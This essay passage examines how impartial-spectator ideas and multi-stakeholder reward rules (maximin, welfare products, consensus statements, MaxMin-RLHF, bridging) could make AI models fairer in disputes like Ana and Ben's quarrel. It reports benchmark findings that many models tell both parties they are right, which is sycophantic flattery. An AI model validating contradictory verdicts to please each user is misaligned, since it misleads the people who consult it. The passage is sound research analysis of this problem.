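In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1951), the philosopher Roderick Firth used the spectator to define moral claims. For Firth, calling Ben's lateness wrong means claiming that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine all of them at once, has no stake in the matter, stays calm, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth says "non-moral" because the definition would be circular if the observer had to know in advance what was wrong.

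Critics object that nobody can work out how an omniscient being would react. The list is still useful for an assistant because it separates qualities that training might supply from knowledge of the facts of a dispute, which training can't supply. Developers can train a model to be calmer and more consistent, and can stop its reward from depending on the user's approval. But the model can't learn from training that Ben sent a message at six, and it can't find out from the conversation if Ana doesn't know and Ben isn't there. Smith also describes his impartial spectator as "well-informed."

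### An equal chance of being Ana or Ben

Smith, Hume and Firth ask what verdict on the dinner would be right. The economist John Harsanyi's observer can answer another question, namely which replies the assistant should give. This observer imagines having an equal chance of being each person affected, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. A rational chooser facing a gamble maximises expected utility, and here that is

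½ U(Ana) + ½ U(Ben)

With more people, the standard becomes the average utility of everyone affected. For a fixed group, the option with the highest average also has the highest total. In the payoff table, the observer picks candour with both users, which has an expected payoff of 2 points, compared with 1.5 if the assistant validates one verdict and 1 if it validates both.

The choice depends on the payoffs and on a common scale for Ana's gains and Ben's losses. If comfort mattered most to both of them, Harsanyi's observer would accept false verdicts, but Smith's spectator would still refuse to call both blameless if one was at fault.

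In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls objected that adding up different people's satisfaction treats them as if they were one person. If the numbers were changed so that validating Ana's verdict left her with 5 and Ben with 0, while candour gave them 2 each, the observer would side with Ana, because the average would be 2.5 rather than 2. Ana may sensibly accept a bad evening for the sake of a better month, because she lives through both, but Ben gets nothing out of her 5 points.

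Utilitarians reply that adding up points gives Ben's the same weight as anyone else's and isn't meant to compensate him. Refusing to add also harms someone, since protecting Ben's 2 points deprives Ana of 3, and she is a separate person too. Harsanyi could add that Ben would have accepted the gamble before he knew which of them he would be, though Rawls could answer that Ben never had the chance to accept it.

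For a widely used assistant, the gamble is partly real. Someone who asks about one quarrel will be the absent party in another, so a policy with the highest average may be the best one for most regular users over the years. That argument fails for people who never use an assistant, because they are always the absent party. The dispute matters when one side has much more to gain, but it doesn't affect the original payoff table, where candour with both produces the highest total and also gives the worse-off person more than any other outcome does.

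### What people choose behind a veil

Rawls had his own device for impartial choice, the veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles for a society without knowing what position they will hold in it. Unlike Harsanyi, he did not let them assume an equal chance of holding each position. Rawls predicted that they would give priority to the worst-off, while Harsanyi predicted that they would choose the highest total utility.

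Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this with an AI assistant. Participants joined a group of four to harvest trees for a small bonus, and some fields had far more trees than others. The other three members were bots, though most participants believed they were people. Each participant chose the assistant's guiding principle. It could help the most disadvantaged players, or it could collect as many trees as possible, which favoured players with rich fields. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and the others chose afterwards.

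| Study | People recruited | What was different | Odds of choosing to help the worst-off, behind the veil compared with knowing one's field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic task | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | 890 | Larger sample | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 891 | A game in real time | 2.2 times |
| 4 | 253 | Players knew the others were bots | 4.5 times |
| 5 | 235 | Principles had only the labels A and B | No significant difference |

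Most people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, as Rawls predicted, and many kept to that choice when they would have gained by switching. After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues gave everyone a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and would now gain by switching, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of the others. The veil had no comparable effect on choices to maximise the harvest. Among people who had made that choice and would now gain by switching, 29% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept it, compared with 33% of the others.

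People seem to have chosen out of concern for fairness rather than to protect themselves against bad luck. In the first study, mentions of fairness in people's explanations accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for 6.5%. People gave these explanations after choosing, though, so some may be rationalisations.

None of this involved blame. The participants divided trees, with at most £1.50 at stake, and had only two principles to choose from, so they could not choose a compromise that guaranteed everyone a minimum and then maximised the rest. In the fifth study, participants could see how the trees would be divided but were not given a description of each principle, and the veil made no detectable difference. The sample was small, so the study may have missed an effect. Still, raters who see only two possible outcomes for Ana and Ben may not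 reason about fairness unless someone describes the principle behind each outcome.

### Turning the spectator into a reward

In the simplest design, the raters are strangers who read both Ana's and Ben's accounts before comparing replies to Ana. The reward model still receives only Ana's account, because the assistant will have only the user's side when someone like her asks.

Suppose raters see 100 quarrels in which the asker's account resembles Ana's. After reading the other side, they prefer a reply that gives the asker some of the blame in 60 cases and one that clears them in 40. The Bradley–Terry lead for the blaming reply is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 points. If the starting model is equally likely to give either reply and β is 0.2, the trained assistant assigns some blame 88% of the time. Its replies reflect how much such accounts usually leave out, but not what each one leaves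 out, so it will blame most of the 40 askers who deserved to be cleared.

Raters who know both sides can do better than that if one of the replies they choose from asks a question. They know that Ben sent a message at six, so they can reward a reply that asks Ana whether he might have tried to reach her. Over many quarrels, the assistant could learn which questions tend to uncover the missing facts. The design needs pairs of accounts, which are hard to get. A company may already hold both Ana's chat and Ben's, but it would need consent from both to show the chats to raters as a pair. A model can write the second account instead, but it may change the facts, as happened in some of ELEPHANT's retellings.

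A developer could also score the two replies together and penalise clearing both tellers:

r(a, y) + r(b, z) − λ · c(y) · c(z)

Here y is the reply to Ana's prompt a, z is the reply to Ben's prompt b, and c is 1 if a reply clears the person who asked. If a reply that clears the asker earns one point more than a candid one, the total is 2 − λ for clearing both people, 1 for clearing one, and 0 for clearing neither. If λ is above 1, the assistant scores highest by clearing exactly one.

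That removes the contradiction, but nothing in the formula favours the person who deserves to be cleared. The assistant might clear whoever writes more appealingly. However large λ is, being candid with both people never scores highest, and in the payoff table the person who gets the only candid reply ends up with 0. The penalty also applies when nobody was at fault. To work well, it would need a separate reward for correct verdicts, which would require a reliable judgement of each quarrel.

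The third possibility comes closest to Harsanyi. Raters read both accounts and compare pairs of replies, with one reply to each person in every pair, before a random draw tells them whose place to imagine themselves in. They could then prefer being candid with both people to validating both, which ratings of the reply to Ana alone can't show. It is hard to give raters a reason to care, since none of them has to live in the flat. They could be paid according to how the real pair got on, but that would require following up every quarrel.

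A simpler version hides from raters which of the two people asked the question. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* draws on Rawls's veil of ignorance and psychological research on deliberate ignorance to look for remedies for biased judgement. Here, the only thing hidden from raters should be whom they are supposed to please. They still need to know about the train and the message.

### Judging on one side of the story

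All of these designs can show raters both accounts, but a deployed assistant usually gets only one. It can judge that account as it stands, give a conditional verdict, ask for what is missing, or decline to judge. A spectator who knew only what Ana wrote would probably say that two hours is very late, and that scolding Ben in front of her parents was harsh whether or not he tried to warn her. A good deal would still depend on whether he did, but only that part of the verdict needs Ben's account.

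Hearing only one side also rewards selective stories. An honest assistant will give Ana part of the blame if she admits the scolding, but may clear her if she leaves it out. People who learn this will have a reason to say less, and those who describe their own conduct frankly will get the harshest replies. Raters who have read both accounts could partly counteract this, because they can see who left things out. A reward model trained on their choices might learn to treat an account that includes the teller's own faults as more trustworthy.

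### Remedies in ELEPHANT

Cheng and colleagues tried several ways to reduce how often models endorse both sides of a conflict. Third-person rewriting, the method closest to Smith's impartial spectator, looks less effective across all eleven models than it did for GPT-4o.

| | Original | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, both sides cleared | 40% | 35% |
| Larger Llama model, both sides cleared | 67% | 68% |
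| GPT-5, both sides cleared | 22% | 36% |
| Average of eleven models, both sides cleared | 48% | 54% |
| Average of eleven models, both sides' feelings validated | 60% | 33% |

The rate fell for three models and rose for eight, while the models became much less sympathetic. The rewriting therefore removed warmth but left the favourable verdicts in place, which is close to the opposite of what Ana and Ben need.

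The rewording probably failed mainly because changing "I" to "someone" doesn't make a one-sided story two-sided. The models also didn't always respond in their new role. Given a post about a person who had cut off a friend, Claude replied as if that person were the user: "Your friend repeatedly ignored clear boundaries".

Asking for the missing perspective worked better on a related measure. When Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to generate two opposite perspectives, the share of advice requests in which it accepted the user's framing fell from 94% to 51%, below the 60% for human advisers. On posts where Reddit users had blamed the writer, the share fell from about 81% to 63%. These figures measure only acceptance of framing, so we can't infer from them whether GPT-4o also stopped clearing both sides. The researchers add that people with a sensitive problem may not want two opposing perspectives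 on it.

The largest reduction came from training a model towards stated values. The researchers took everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, each labelled with the values behind it, and had GPT-4o write a first-person prompt defending each action. Both prompts ended with a question such as "Am I being reasonable?" They then used DPO to train a small Llama model to answer yes to the person whose action fitted a chosen value and no to the other. Nothing else in ELEPHANT comes as close to penalising a model for telling both sides they are right, since each pair of examples trains it to give opposite answers to the two sides.

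| Value used in training | Both sides cleared |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Honesty | 59% |
| Trust | 41% |
| Self-expression | 40% |
| Responsibility | 23% |

A drop from 69% to 23% with only 229 training examples suggests that the habit is fairly easy to change, at least in a small model. But the model could answer only yes or no, and a model that had simply become stricter with everyone would also score well. The researchers don't report how often the trained models blamed the right person. The spread between values also matters, because a developer has to choose a value before training, and someone whose quarrel is about self-expression may not accept a judge trained on responsibility.

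Scores can also be low because replies contain no verdict. In one test, a version of the same small Llama tuned for truthfulness cleared both sides in only 25% of pairs, but in 75% of pairs at least one reply contained no verdict. Nearly all the remaining pairs got two favourable verdicts. The larger Llama with the same tuning cleared both sides in about 62% of pairs, down from 67%. Tuning for factual truthfulness evidently does little to make a model consistent about blame.

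### Whose norms the spectator applies

An impartial judge still needs standards, and Smith held that people learn moral rules by watching what those around them admire and condemn. A spectator trained on Reddit verdicts will therefore judge by Reddit's norms, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge are largely Western and American. If Ben grew up where guests expect dinner to start late, such a judge may be impartial between him and Ana as individuals but not between the customs they grew up with.

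Testing only for consistency seems to avoid this problem, since a model can contradict itself under any set of norms. The researchers ran this test on 858 scenarios based on customs from 75 countries, such as greetings and gifts. In each scenario one person broke a custom and another took offence, and each asked the model whether they were right. Claude answered yes to both in 10% of pairs, DeepSeek in 11%, Gemini in 49% and GPT-4o in 50%. Consistency in one setting is evidently a poor guide to consistency in another, since on the Reddit quarrels Gemini had been among the most consistent models, with a rate of 15%, and DeepSeek among the least, with 65%.

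Some of those double endorsements may be justified, because a visitor can make an innocent mistake that a host reasonably minds. A low rate of double endorsement also doesn't show that a model is neutral. A model that always sided with the offended host would never contradict itself, but it would impose the local custom every time.

DeepMind (2020) suggests that choosing principles behind a veil could help people with different values to agree. The harvesting experiments provide some support for this. In the first study, political orientation accounted for no more than 2.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil. But the participants all lived in the United Kingdom, so the experiments don't show whether people from different cultures would agree.

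Hume's version gives a more local answer because its spectator takes the position of the people who deal with Ana and Ben. A developer could approximate this by recruiting raters who share the parties' background. If Ana and Ben have different backgrounds, no single group of raters is enough, and the assistant should name the custom it is relying on. If it tells Ben that two hours is late by the standards of Ana's family, he can check that claim, and it may be more useful to him than being told only that two hours is late.

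### People who want support, not a judge

Someone who has just been humiliated at dinner may want comfort more than a judgment about who was right. The spectator standard can allow for that, because it limits the verdicts an assistant gives but doesn't require it to give one. If Ana says she only needs to vent, the assistant can sympathize without giving a verdict, and this isn't unfair to Ben. Even friends don't always take sides. Cheng and colleagues point out that a friend giving relationship advice may consider everyone it affects, partly because the friend has to go on living among them.

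The objection is stronger against crude versions of the reward. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote deliberately cold replies that passed ELEPHANT's scores for single replies, so a developer who trained against those scores could get an assistant that is merely cold. ELEPHANT's paired verdicts don't have this fault because sympathy doesn't affect them.

Smith would have questioned the wish for a purely sympathetic listener. He thought a friend's company calms us and a stranger's calms us more, because we lower our passions to a level the other person can share. He therefore advised people in trouble to seek out strangers rather than rely on the indulgence of close friends. This is a guess about human nature, not an experimental result, and it suits minor upsets better than bereavement.

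Offering the other person's view is least suitable in cases of abuse. A woman who writes that her partner hits her, and gets a reply about how he might see it, could reasonably conclude that the assistant doubts her. Impartiality doesn't require such a reply. The spectator favours neither person in advance but can condemn an act without hesitation, and nothing her partner might add about his evening would make hitting her acceptable. But an assistant trained on thousands of ordinary quarrels, in which people usually leave out their own faults, may doubt her account in the same way. Raters would need to see many cases of abuse so that the reward model learns when a missing account could change the verdict.

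## Rewards built from several parties' ratings, and trials of them

A developer could let Ana and Ben judge for themselves instead of having an impartial spectator judge on their behalf. Each would rate every reply that affects them, including replies to the other person, and training would use the combined ratings. This is a multi-stakeholder reward, a training reward computed from the ratings or interests of several affected parties. It would give Ben a say in the replies Ana gets. But someone has to decide how to combine the ratings, and reasonable methods lead to different replies.

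### Three rules for combining scores

This example reuses the friend's neutral account of the dinner, with the answers a ("Ana is right"), m ("both have a point") and b ("Ben is right"). Raters from two groups now score each answer from 0 to 10.

| | a | m | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 55% of raters | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Score from 45% of raters | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Weighted mean | 5.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Lowest score from any group | 0 | 5 | 0 |
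| Weighted product | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted mean weights each group by its size, as Harsanyi's observer would, and selects a. The worst-off rule, or maximin, ranks answers by the lowest score any group gives them, and selects m. The product rule multiplies the groups' scores, each raised to the power of the group's share of raters. A single zero makes the product zero, so this rule also selects m.

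The last two rules can also disagree. If the smaller group scored a at 4, the worst-off rule would still select m, by 5 to 4, but the product rule would select a, by 6.6 to 5, because the larger group gains much more from a than the smaller group loses.

One formula covers all three rules:

W(y) = (Σ wᵢ · uᵢ(y)^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ(y) is group i's score for answer y, wᵢ is its share of raters, and α sets how much inequality matters. When α is 0, W is the mean. W becomes the product as α approaches 1, and the lowest score as α grows without limit. In the table, even a slight aversion to unequal outcomes, with α just above about 0.14, changes the best answer from a to m.

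Ratings can't show what α should be. Answer m scores five points lower than a with each person in the larger group and five points higher with each person in the smaller one. Whether that tradeoff is fair is a moral question, and a developer who averages the scores takes a position on it, even without thinking about it.

The rules also don't account for what happened at the dinner, so the winning answer can present a false balance. And if only average scores matter, tossing a coin between a and b is as good as m under all three rules, since each group's expected score is then 5. People asking who was at fault are unlikely to see the two as equivalent.

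### Statements that both sides can endorse

The best-tested systems of this kind write one statement for a whole group. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues asked people in Britain for written opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A language model drafted statements that the group might agree on. A reward model then predicted how much each member would like each draft, and a welfare rule combined the predictions.

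Participants preferred the resulting statements more than 70% of the time over those of a model that had only been given instructions, and more than 65% of the time over the best opinion written by a person. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to dissent, which suggests that the statements reflected what people had written.

Changing the welfare rule made no clear difference. We would expect this if a well-written statement can please nearly everyone, because the same draft would then have both the best average rating and the best minimum rating. The three rules select different drafts only when pleasing one group makes another less satisfied, so we can learn little from this result about which rule would suit Ana and Ben.

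Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed the idea into a system they call the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas. It works like a mediator who meets each side privately:

1. Each person in a group of about five privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
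2. One model drafts many candidate statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The group sees the leading candidates and ranks them for real.
5. Each person criticises the winner in private. The system drafts revisions, and the group votes again.

To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators weren't professionals, but they had some training and could earn a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20% longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer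 and more informative, but saw no difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The criticisms helped, as people in three further sets of groups preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. Opinions also moved closer together. In the first set, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side of a question rose from 23% to 39%, with no such change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. Opinions seemed to converge even in rounds that the human mediator won, so private mediation may matter more than whether the mediator is a machine.

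### What the voting rule can do for two people

The Habermas Machine uses rankings, whereas its predecessor used scores. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay about the system, explains that scores assume one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's, and that they reward people who overstate it. The essay gives the Schulze method as an example of a suitable voting rule. The rule that Tessler and colleagues used also prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, which avoids the problem that paraphrases cause in ordinary reward models.

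But rankings leave out how satisfied each party is with an answer, and the worst-off rule depends on that information. When one answer beats every other head to head, the Schulze method always selects it. With the 55% and 45% groups above, it selects answer *a*, and the smaller group gets nothing.

Minorities fared better than this in the trials. By a measure based on wording, the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, which matched the minority's average share of the group, and the statements revised after the criticisms gave them 0.36. The voting rule gives no extra weight to minorities, so the increase probably came from the redrafting. People's own views still drifted towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

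The voting rule helps even less when there are only two voters, because the Schulze method can then discard a candidate only if both voters prefer some other one. If Ana ranks the answers a, m, b and Ben ranks them b, m, a, every comparison is a 1–1 tie, and so is the election. Anything that helps Ana and Ben agree has to come from the drafting, for instance a statement that Ben should have rung and Ana should have waited until her parents had gone.

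Larger groups have the opposite problem, because fewer statements are acceptable to everyone. If each person independently has a 90% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that five people all accept it is 59%. For a hundred people it is about 0.003%. The essay warns that a system optimised for endorsement might give large groups short, bland statements. It suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages.

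The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts either. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. Their virtual citizens' assembly, with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, left out the expert testimony that such assemblies normally hear. In a dispute over fault, two people could agree on a comfortable account that neither would defend if they saw the train times.

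These participants really did disagree, but their differences were of opinion and they had little at stake. No one paid more tax or lost a vote because of a group statement. Ana and Ben might both endorse a fair summary of their quarrel and still disagree about who should apologise. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, objects that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. That objection is especially strong for flatmates, since kind words from a third party did little to reconcile people in the burst-pipe experiment.

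### Training for the worst-off group

A consensus statement is one text for one group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the worst-off rule to an assistant's whole policy. Their objective is to find the policy π that maximises

min over groups u of E[rᵤ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where rᵤ is the reward model for group u. Nobody has to label the groups in advance. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. When it trains the assistant, it checks at each step which group is doing worst and adjusts the policy in that group's favour.

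Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how far ordinary RLHF falls short for a group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the raters shrinks. They saw the effect of a shrinking share when they varied the mix of two groups whose choices GPT-4 had simulated. A single reward model predicted 70% of one group's choices when the groups were equal in size, but only 42%, worse than guessing, when that group was outnumbered ten to one.

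They then trained a language model with seven billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the starting model. These are the win rates for one of three pairs of simulated groups:

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, first group ten times as large | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Worst-off rule | 57.5% | 60.0% |

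After ordinary training on the lopsided data, the smaller group liked the model's answers less than those of the untrained model. The worst-off rule avoided this. But the first row is the fairer baseline, because the raters in the main dataset were evenly split. On the other two pairs of groups, the second group gained only two or three points over that baseline. The test used 50 prompts, so differences that small could be due to chance.

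The first group didn't lose anything, but the simulated users disagreed about matters such as style and length. In a smaller experiment, one group wanted cheerful film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can be both. When one group wants to hear "Ana is right" and the other wants to hear "Ben is right", a gain for one is a loss for the other, so no training method can make both groups happy with the verdict.

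Another difficulty in comparing groups is that comparisons between answers fix only the gaps between a group's scores, so a developer could add ten points to every score from the smaller group without contradicting its choices. Changing the scores this way is harmless in ordinary training but not under the worst-off rule. The smaller group would then score the three answers at 10, 15 and 20, answer a would have a lowest score of 10, and the rule would select a instead of m. To identify the worst-off group, a developer needs a common zero that choices between answers don't supply, such as how satisfied each group was with the starting model.

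*MPO* (2025) shows that the worst-off objective is closely related to a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weights chosen to make the sum as small as possible. This puts all the weight on the group doing worst. A developer who finds that too extreme can instead maximise average welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a chosen level. Wojtowicz and colleagues take this approach and prove that it amounts to giving extra weight to exactly those people who would otherwise fall below that level.

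One analysis used the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Without a floor on each person's welfare, some people were worse off than if the assistant had chosen between the answers at random, both under ordinary RLHF and when the goal was the highest average welfare. A floor prevented this harm but lowered the average, and a tighter floor lowered it more. Most of the reduction came from accommodating a few people. The preferences were real, but nobody received the answers selected by the calculations.

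### Proportional answers and explicit voting rules

A developer could also try to represent each group in proportion to its size. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider two answers with, for example, 50.1% and 49.9% support. Without a penalty for drift, both RLHF and Nash learning give the first answer every time. If a few raters change their minds, both switch completely to the second.

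Kim and colleagues would rather give each answer about as often as raters rank it first. Pairwise comparisons only set an upper limit on the share of raters who rank an answer first. Those raters must prefer it to every rival, so their share can't exceed the answer's lowest share of votes against any one rival. The method gives each answer with a probability proportional to this limit.

For the 55% and 45% groups, the limits are 0.55 for a, 0.45 for m and 0.45 for b. Dividing each by their total, 1.45, gives probabilities of 38% for a and 31% each for m and b. m gets almost a third because the comparisons don't show that nobody ranks it first. Each group hears its favourite verdict about 69% as often as its size would warrant.

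In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, this method gave every group's favourite at least 49% of its proportional share, while RLHF gave some favourites no chance. But the proportional method's choices beat a randomly chosen film in 60% of comparisons, against 78% for RLHF. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee proportionality and also always pick the head-to-head winner when one exists. They add a setting that adjusts the balance between these two goals.

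The results were less clear when they trained a small language model. On made-up questions about favourite colours, the trade-off was similar. On ordinary prompts, with GPT-4.1 judging the answers for different kinds of user, the proportional method was clearly better than DPO at representing style preferences but barely better at representing expertise preferences. The win rates were almost the same.

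Like the lotteries of Nash learning, proportional answers suit films better than blame.

Other researchers keep a single ranking but let the developer choose the voting rule. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design two replacements for the loss function that makes ordinary reward models follow the Borda count. One approximates the Copeland rule, which counts head-to-head wins. The other follows the Kemeny rule, which looks for the ranking that contradicts as few of the raters' choices as possible. Its loss for a single comparison is

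σ(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / τ)

When τ is close to zero, this is almost exactly 1 if the model ranks the pair the wrong way round and 0 if it doesn't, so the training objective is in effect a count of wrongly ranked pairs.

Of the 100 earlier raters, 55 ranked the answers a > m > b, 25 ranked them b > m > a, and 20 ranked them m > b > a. Ordinary training put m first. The Kemeny loss would put a first, because the ranking a > m > b contradicts 115 of the raters' 300 pairwise choices, while m > a > b contradicts 125.

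An and colleagues tested the losses on synthetic preferences over five to nine options, without training a language model. The Kemeny version came consistently closer to the intended ranking than the ordinary loss did. The Copeland version found the right winner when there was a stable majority, but was sensitive to near-ties. The main benefit is that the developer has to name a voting rule and can then defend it, though neither rule would protect the 45%.

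### Raters who have a reason to lie

People affected by a reply are worth asking for ratings because they have a stake in it, but that stake also gives them a reason to exaggerate, whereas a paid annotator gains nothing by misreporting. If Ben's ratings count towards how the assistant answers Ana, he can give zero to every reply that doesn't tell her to say sorry, because he might get an apology that way.

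In the first table, a has the highest mean score, though it is worth nothing to the smaller group. If that group scores m at 10 instead of 5, m's mean rises to 7.25 and m wins. The larger group can respond by scoring m at 0, which lowers m's mean to 4.5, and a wins again. Once both groups exaggerate like this, the scores no longer show how strongly anyone feels, and the method becomes a crude vote.

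Under the worst-off rule, a group can gain by understating how much it likes an option. In the earlier version where the smaller group scored a at 4, m won by 5 to 4. If the larger group falsely scores m at 3, the lowest score for m drops to 3 and a wins.

Lying about rankings is riskier. In the example with groups of 55, 25 and 20 raters, the 55 prefer answer a, but ordinary training favours m. If 20 of them falsely rank m last, a wins, but if all 55 do, the winner is b, the answer they like least. A group would have to coordinate how many of its members lie, which is hard for raters who never meet.

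Some methods remove the incentive to lie. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by lying if every question offers two options, the method uses only which one each rater prefers, and extra support never counts against an option. One such method lets a randomly chosen rater decide each question. It doesn't account for how strongly raters feel, so it can do very badly when a few people have a great deal at stake and most people mildly prefer the opposite. In data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the loss was limited because few disagreements had that pattern. A private quarrel might well have that pattern, since one person's home life can depend on a reply that strangers barely care about.

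Kim and colleagues' method limits how much a group of raters can gain by lying, but doesn't eliminate the gain. If the group makes up a share w of the raters, lying can't raise the probability of its favourite answer above (1 + w)/2, so a fifth of the raters could never push it past 60%. In the film data, lying raised that probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 points under Nash learning. With a moderate setting of the new method, the gain was less than a tenth of a point.

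Wojtowicz and colleagues find that ordinary RLHF approaches a method in which raters gain nothing by lying, provided that they choose consistently. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result because the two describe different assistants. In Kim and colleagues' version, the assistant always gives the top-scoring answer, so a small lie can change every reply. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' version, it varies its answers roughly as raters varied in their choices, so a rater who already votes for their favourite gains nothing more by lying. Real assistants fall somewhere between the two. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, list robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems.

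### Approval that crosses camps

Bridging takes a different approach to a divided set of raters by rewarding approval from people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. The system models each rating as

rating = μ + bᵢ + cₙ + fᵢ · gₙ

Here μ is a constant, bᵢ is how generous rater i tends to be, and cₙ is how helpful note n seems after accounting for the other terms. The last term is the match between the rater's viewpoint fᵢ and the note's viewpoint gₙ. The system infers these viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, without being told who is on the left or the right. A note becomes public if cₙ is high enough. Praise from people who share the note's viewpoint is mostly attributed to the last term, so it raises cₙ only a little.

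Suppose 70% of raters belong to one camp, which the model places at +1, and 30% to another, which it places at −1. The first camp rates a partisan note 1 and the second rates it 0. Both rate a plainer note 0.6. On a simple average, the partisan note wins by 0.7 to 0.6. In the model, the partisan note has a baseline (μ + cₙ) of 0.5 and a viewpoint term of 0.5. The plainer note has a baseline of 0.6 and no viewpoint term, so it wins because its baseline is higher.

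This depends on where the model sets zero. If zero were at the average rater instead of halfway between the camps, the partisan note's baseline would be 0.7, and the majority would win again. Bridging also differs from the worst-off rule. A note that gets 1 from one camp and 0.3 from the other has a baseline of 0.65 and beats the plainer note, although the second camp likes it much less than the plainer one.

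The published notes seem to be reliable. In a 2024 study in *JAMA*, Matthew Allen and colleagues judged 97.5% of 205 sampled notes about Covid-19 vaccines to be accurate. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* also cites evidence that the system is good at identifying poor information. Speed and coverage are weaknesses. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found in 2024 that introducing notes had not significantly reduced engagement with misleading posts, and suggested that notes appear too late, after a post has done most of its spreading. Roughly nine in ten proposed notes never get enough support to be published.

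The two weaknesses come partly from requiring agreement across camps, which takes time and may never come on the most divisive subjects. If one camp rejects a true statement, the note that contains it stays hidden. Bridging is therefore less likely than a compromise to produce a false statement that pleases both sides, but it often results in no note being shown.

Community Notes involves more opposition than the other systems, because its raters belong to rival political camps and a published note can embarrass a post's author. But most of the raters are bystanders. To use bridging for Ana's question, a developer could reward replies that appeal both to raters who usually side with the person kept waiting and to raters who usually side with the person told off. This might favour "two hours is very late, and it would have been kinder to talk to him afterwards" over either one-sided verdict,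 but Ana's own rating would count for very little.

### Asking users what they want to see

A developer might avoid these problems by measuring each user's satisfaction more carefully. Social media offers a test, because its ranking systems optimise for individual users and the results affect people outside the conversation. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) reports an audit of Twitter's algorithm, which ranked posts by predicting whether a user would reply, repost, linger and so on.

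In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. To control for the possibility that people choose to follow angry accounts, the researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

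| Effect of the algorithm, compared with the most recent tweets | Standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |

The effects are modest, except for anger, but the study measured only ten tweets and regular users see far more. Earlier experiments at Twitter had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time there, but users didn't prefer the political tweets it chose, so engagement was evidently a poor measure of what they wanted.

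Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the tweets that each user said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility towards opponents than the algorithm's list. Asking users what they valued therefore also helped the opponents whom the tweets attacked, although the method gave no separate weight to the opponents' interests. They benefited only because many users, on reflection, would rather not read attacks.

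The third list may also have shown people more of what they already believed. Someone who dislikes abuse may still like agreement, and ranking by stated preference satisfies both tastes. The finding is exploratory, and no one used this list as their actual feed, so its longer-term effects are unknown.

A thumbs-up is more like a stated preference than like lingering on a tweet, so an assistant trained on approval might already avoid the crudest hostility. If Ana is like these users, she would rate a reply that insulted Ben poorly, but she might still rate highly a polite one that blamed him entirely.

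## Tests of agents that serve opposed people

An assistant can tell Ana and Ben different things, but an agent that runs their shared calendar must either invite her parents for Saturday or keep the day free. In the formulation by Yang and colleagues described earlier, the agent should choose the permitted action with the highest weighted sum of the two people's utilities. Two kinds of rule limit F, the set of permitted actions. The agent may not grant one person's request over a conflicting one from someone with more authority, and it may not reveal private information to anyone who lacks permission to see it.

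Suppose a visit from Ana's parents is worth 3 to Ana and nothing to Ben, while a free Saturday is worth 2 to Ben and nothing to Ana. If the agent weights Ana and Ben equally, it invites her parents. It keeps Saturday free only if Ben's weight is more than one and a half times Ana's.

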